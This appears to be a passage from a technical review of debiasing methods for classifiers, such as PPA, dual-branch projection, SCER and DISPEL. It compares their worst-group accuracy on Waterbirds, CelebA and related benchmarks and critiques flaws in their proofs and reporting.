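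"Without group labels" usually refers to training only. Project-Probe-Aggregate, dual-branch cross-projection and JTT all use group labels in the validation set to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. Theory suggests a value of 1 for τ, the main setting in Project-Probe-Aggregate. Fixing τ at 1 instead of tuning it with these labels lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.3% to 82.7% and made no difference on CelebA.

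Average accuracy is also ambiguous because it depends on how the groups are weighted. Zhu and colleagues report that standard training on Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50 gives 93.5% accuracy on average and 7.9% on the worst group. Every group makes up at least 11% of the test photographs, so a classifier that fails on 92% of one group can't exceed 90% on the unweighted test set. Their average must weight each group by its share of the training data, where waterbirds on land make up about 1%. An unweighted average would count mistakes on that group about ten times as heavily.

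### Projecting out the class to expose the bias

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA) uses projection to find minority examples. Unlike the methods described so far, it deletes the *class* signal and keeps the bias. It works on frozen CLIP image embeddings in three steps.

1. **Project.** Project the text embeddings of the class names out of every image embedding. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from what is left.
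2. **Probe.** Flag the training images that this classifier gets wrong. Flagged and unflagged images of each class form separate pseudo-groups. Train a second linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict the pseudo-group.
3. **Aggregate.** Add up the second classifier's weight vectors for the pseudo-groups of each class. The sums are the weights of the final classifier.

Zhu and colleagues prove for linear regression that the projection in the first step can increase reliance on the bias. Let r_s be the part of the bias feature that the remaining features can't explain, and r_o the corresponding part of the deleted class signal. The weight on the bias feature changes from γ to

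γ′ = γ + (r_s·r_o)/(r_s·r_s)

In the earlier example, bird and background agree in 95% of photographs, and a regression on the bird signal alone gives the background a weight of 0. If the projection deletes the bird signal completely, the background's weight rises to 0.9. The classifier then gets most waterbirds on land wrong, so its mistakes are more useful for identifying the minority groups.

On the Waterbirds training set, PPA flagged 80.4% of the worst group (its recall), or 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and JTT flagged 78.6%, or 44. PPA was more precise. It flagged about 102 photographs in total, of which 44.3% belonged to the worst group (its precision), while JTT flagged about 183, with a precision of 24.1%. Some of the other flagged photographs may show landbirds on water, which are also a minority group.

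In the second step, an offset of τ ln β_g is added to each pseudo-group's score during training but not during prediction, where β_g is the group's share of the data. The offset lowers the scores of rare groups the most, so the classifier has to learn higher scores for them. With the true group sizes of Waterbirds and τ = 1, the offsets for landbirds on land and waterbirds on land differ by ln(3,498/56), or about 4.1.

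Zhu and colleagues also claim to prove that the final classifier minimises the average error over groups, but the proof contains a mistake. The best rule scores each class by adding the image's likelihoods under that class's groups. PPA adds the logarithms of these likelihoods, which is equivalent to multiplying them. Suppose an image has likelihoods of 9 and 0.1 in the two waterbird groups and 2 in each landbird group. The sums are 9.1 and 4, so the best rule predicts "waterbird", but the products are 0.9 and 4, so PPA predicts "landbird". The two rules agree in the simplest case, where bird and background shift the embedding in perpendicular directions and the noise is the same in every direction.

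The accuracy results don't depend on that proof. The table shows how much each part contributes to worst-group accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Projection, no offset | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Offset, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Both (PPA) | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Offset with true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

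Most of the gain on Waterbirds comes from the offset, and the projection adds only 2.7 points. On CelebA, the projection adds 21.1 points and brings PPA within half a point of the version that uses true group labels. With ViT-L/14, PPA's worst-group accuracy was 87.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

Zhu and colleagues say PPA beats the previous best method by 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.4 on CelebA, both with ResNet-50. But their table includes a stronger competitor, contrastive adapters, which PPA beats by only 0.6 and 1.1 points. They also note that PPA requires a text encoder that has learned the classes, and an encoder may not have learned a class such as a specific illness on an X-ray.

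### Two branches that project each other out

Dual-branch cross-projection learns one embedding for the task and another for the bias, both from the same frozen vision transformer. Each branch has its own linear classifier and a short sequence of extra input vectors, called prompts, which are trained together. The task branch's classifier predicts the class, and the bias branch's classifier predicts the bias attribute.

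Let h_y and h_a be an image's embeddings in the task and bias branches. Let the columns of B_y and B_a be perpendicular unit vectors that span the weights of the two classifiers. Before classifying, the method computes

h̃_y = (I − B_aB_aᵀ)h_y and h̃_a = (I − B_yB_yᵀ)h_a

The left-hand equation has the same form as a step of INLP, whose probes can pick up task features. Here the bias classifier trains on embeddings with the current task direction removed, which should reduce that problem. The method also recomputes the projections at every step, so the prompts can adapt to them. Both branches train with Group DRO.

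Group DRO needs bias labels, which Zhao and colleagues infer from the images. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to break each image into separate concepts. They then train a classifier to predict the class from these concepts, and treat the concepts that most influence its confident predictions as the suspected bias. On the CelebA training set, the inferred labels were correct for 50% to 99% of the images, depending on the group. They also group the images using labels inferred by an existing method called XRM.

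The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 93.1% and 92.3%. The next table shows how much the two-branch design added to worst-group accuracy.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One branch, concept labels | 85.6 | 84.4 | 75.9 | 87.2 |
| Two branches, concept labels | 83.3 | 88.7 | 71.8 | 88.4 |
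| One branch, both sources of labels | 86.9 | 88.9 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Two branches, both sources of labels | 90.8 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 |

With both sources of labels, the second branch and its projections helped on every dataset, but by less than a point on MetaShift and Colored MNIST. With concept labels alone, they lowered the score on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Label quality seems to be the main reason, at least on Waterbirds, where the two-branch version without XRM reached 90.4% when it had the true bias labels. No version has two branches without the projections, so it is unclear whether the second branch or the projections produced the gains.

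Zhao and colleagues emphasise that they train only about 94,000 parameters, 0.11% of the vision transformer. This count omits the diffusion model, which they also have to train.

### Penalising a bias direction during training

SCER, the method of *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, trains the whole network with Group DRO and adds a penalty for relying on a bias direction. The bias direction Δ_spur is the within-class difference in means, averaged over the classes. A task direction, Δ_core, averages the differences between classes within each bias value. For a classifier with weights w and embeddings with covariance matrix Σ, reliance on a direction Δ is

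w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The ratio is the change in score when an embedding moves by Δ, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Training lowers this ratio for the bias direction and raises it for the task direction. The penalty lets the network keep a bias feature that its classifier doesn't use, whereas projection would delete it.

The published formula doesn't quite match this idea. It takes the absolute value of every coordinate of a difference, which can change the direction. For example, (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8). It also averages the ratio over the classes' weight vectors. In a two-class task, these vectors are often nearly opposite, and then the ratios cancel however much the classifier relies on the bias. The proof uses signed differences and a single weight vector, so it doesn't cover the penalty as written.

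SCER's worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 91.0% and 90.4% for DFR in the same table. It beat Group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds, but the Group DRO figure comes from another paper. Colored MNIST provides a cleaner test of the penalty. Colour and class agreed in 95% of the training images, and worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without the penalty and 72.8% with it. A quarter of the labels in that dataset are deliberately wrong, so scores can't go much above 75%.

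### When a group is missing from the data

Group DRO can't give weight to a group that has no training examples, and DFR can't include such a group in its balanced set. A bias direction may still be measurable, because the difference between bias values in one class can be used for a class where one of those values is missing. Gupta and colleagues found that the background directions measured from landbirds and from waterbirds were similarly useful.

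SCER's penalty can use the same fact. On a version of Colored MNIST with one of the four groups missing from training, SCER had a worst-group accuracy of 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO and 9.7% for standard training.

An earlier method, DISPEL, fills the gap with artificial examples. Xue and colleagues replace an embedding x from a larger dataset with

(1 − s)x + sx′

where x′ comes from a small set of examples with known groups and s controls the strength of the mixing. The new embedding keeps the label of x. Normally x′ has the same label, but if the small set has no example of that class, DISPEL takes x′ from another class. A new last layer then trains on the mixed embeddings.

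DISPEL was tested on CivilComments with all non-toxic comments that mention Black people removed from the training data. A BERT model trained on this data classified only 17.3% of such comments correctly. DISPEL mixed toxic comments that mention Black people into non-toxic ones, so that the mention no longer appeared only with the label "toxic". This raised worst-group accuracy to 62.8%, with an average accuracy of 91.6%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 18.4% and DFR 18.2%. Neither this test nor SCER's included a projection method, so they don't show whether projection has an advantage when a group is missing from the training data.

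### A separate threshold for each group

An alternative is *conformal prediction*, which leaves the embedding and classifier unchanged. It outputs a set of labels, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct label at a stated rate, such as 90%. Octadion and colleagues applied it to a standard classifier on CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds. With a single threshold, the sets contained the correct label for 89% of all photographs but only 51% of waterbirds on land. With a separate threshold for each group, the lowest rate in any group rose to 85%.

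Projection added little to this. Deleting up to 20 directions that predict the background raised the rate from 85.4% to 87.6%, the largest change in any of the four settings tested. But separate thresholds also make the sets larger, from an average of 0.98 labels to 1.21, and a set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" doesn't help identify the bird. They also require the background of each new photograph, or a classifier that predicts it.

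### Cost and accuracy on the same networks

The results that Zhu and colleagues report for two frozen CLIP encoders come closest to a like-for-like comparison. "Calibrated projection" is again the method of Chuang and colleagues. Each of the last four columns gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Training labels | What it trains | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
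|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | none | nothing | 54.2 / 92.4 | 26.5 / 88.2 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| Calibrated projection | none | nothing | 74.0 / 78.7 | 68.8 / 84.5 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| Standard training | class | classifier | 7.9 / 93.5 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| JTT | class | classifier, twice | 61.7 / 90.6 | 83.6 / 97.3 | 60.2 / 79.9 | 75.6 / 93.3 |
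| PPA | class | two classifiers | 84.3 / 88.3 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| DFR | class and group | classifier | 73.2 / 83.8 | 89.7 / 97.8 | 80.0 / 92.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 |
| Group DRO | class and group | classifier | 75.1 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 96.4 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 88.3 / 91.2 |

The methods that train a classifier also used group labels for validation. Even within this table, the results aren't fully comparable. The calibrated projection's worst-group figures on Waterbirds match to the decimal those that Molahasani and colleagues list, so they were probably copied from an earlier paper, perhaps with different class prompts. The projection's gain over the zero-shot row is therefore unreliable, especially on CelebA with ViT-L/14, where other papers report about 73% for uncorrected CLIP.

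With ResNet-50, projection does about as well for the worst group as DFR and Group DRO, and it needs no images, labels or training. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy is 22 points below Group DRO's on Waterbirds and 12 points below on CelebA. Projection also has lower average accuracy on Waterbirds than any trained method in the table. PPA, which needs only class labels for training, beats projection by 9 to 18 points for the worst group in every column.

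Projection loses most of its efficiency advantage when the bias direction has to come from labelled images, because anyone with class and bias labels for those images can use them for DFR, which also leaves the network frozen and trains only a linear layer. JSE needs the same labels and refits the last layer too, so the reason to choose it over DFR would have to be higher accuracy. Projection keeps its advantage when the last layer can't be changed and the same correction suits every class. Delzer and Bender point out that a cue can be misleading for one class and legitimate evidence for another, while P-ClArC removes it for both.

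Projection can also be combined with reweighting, as in PRIFT.
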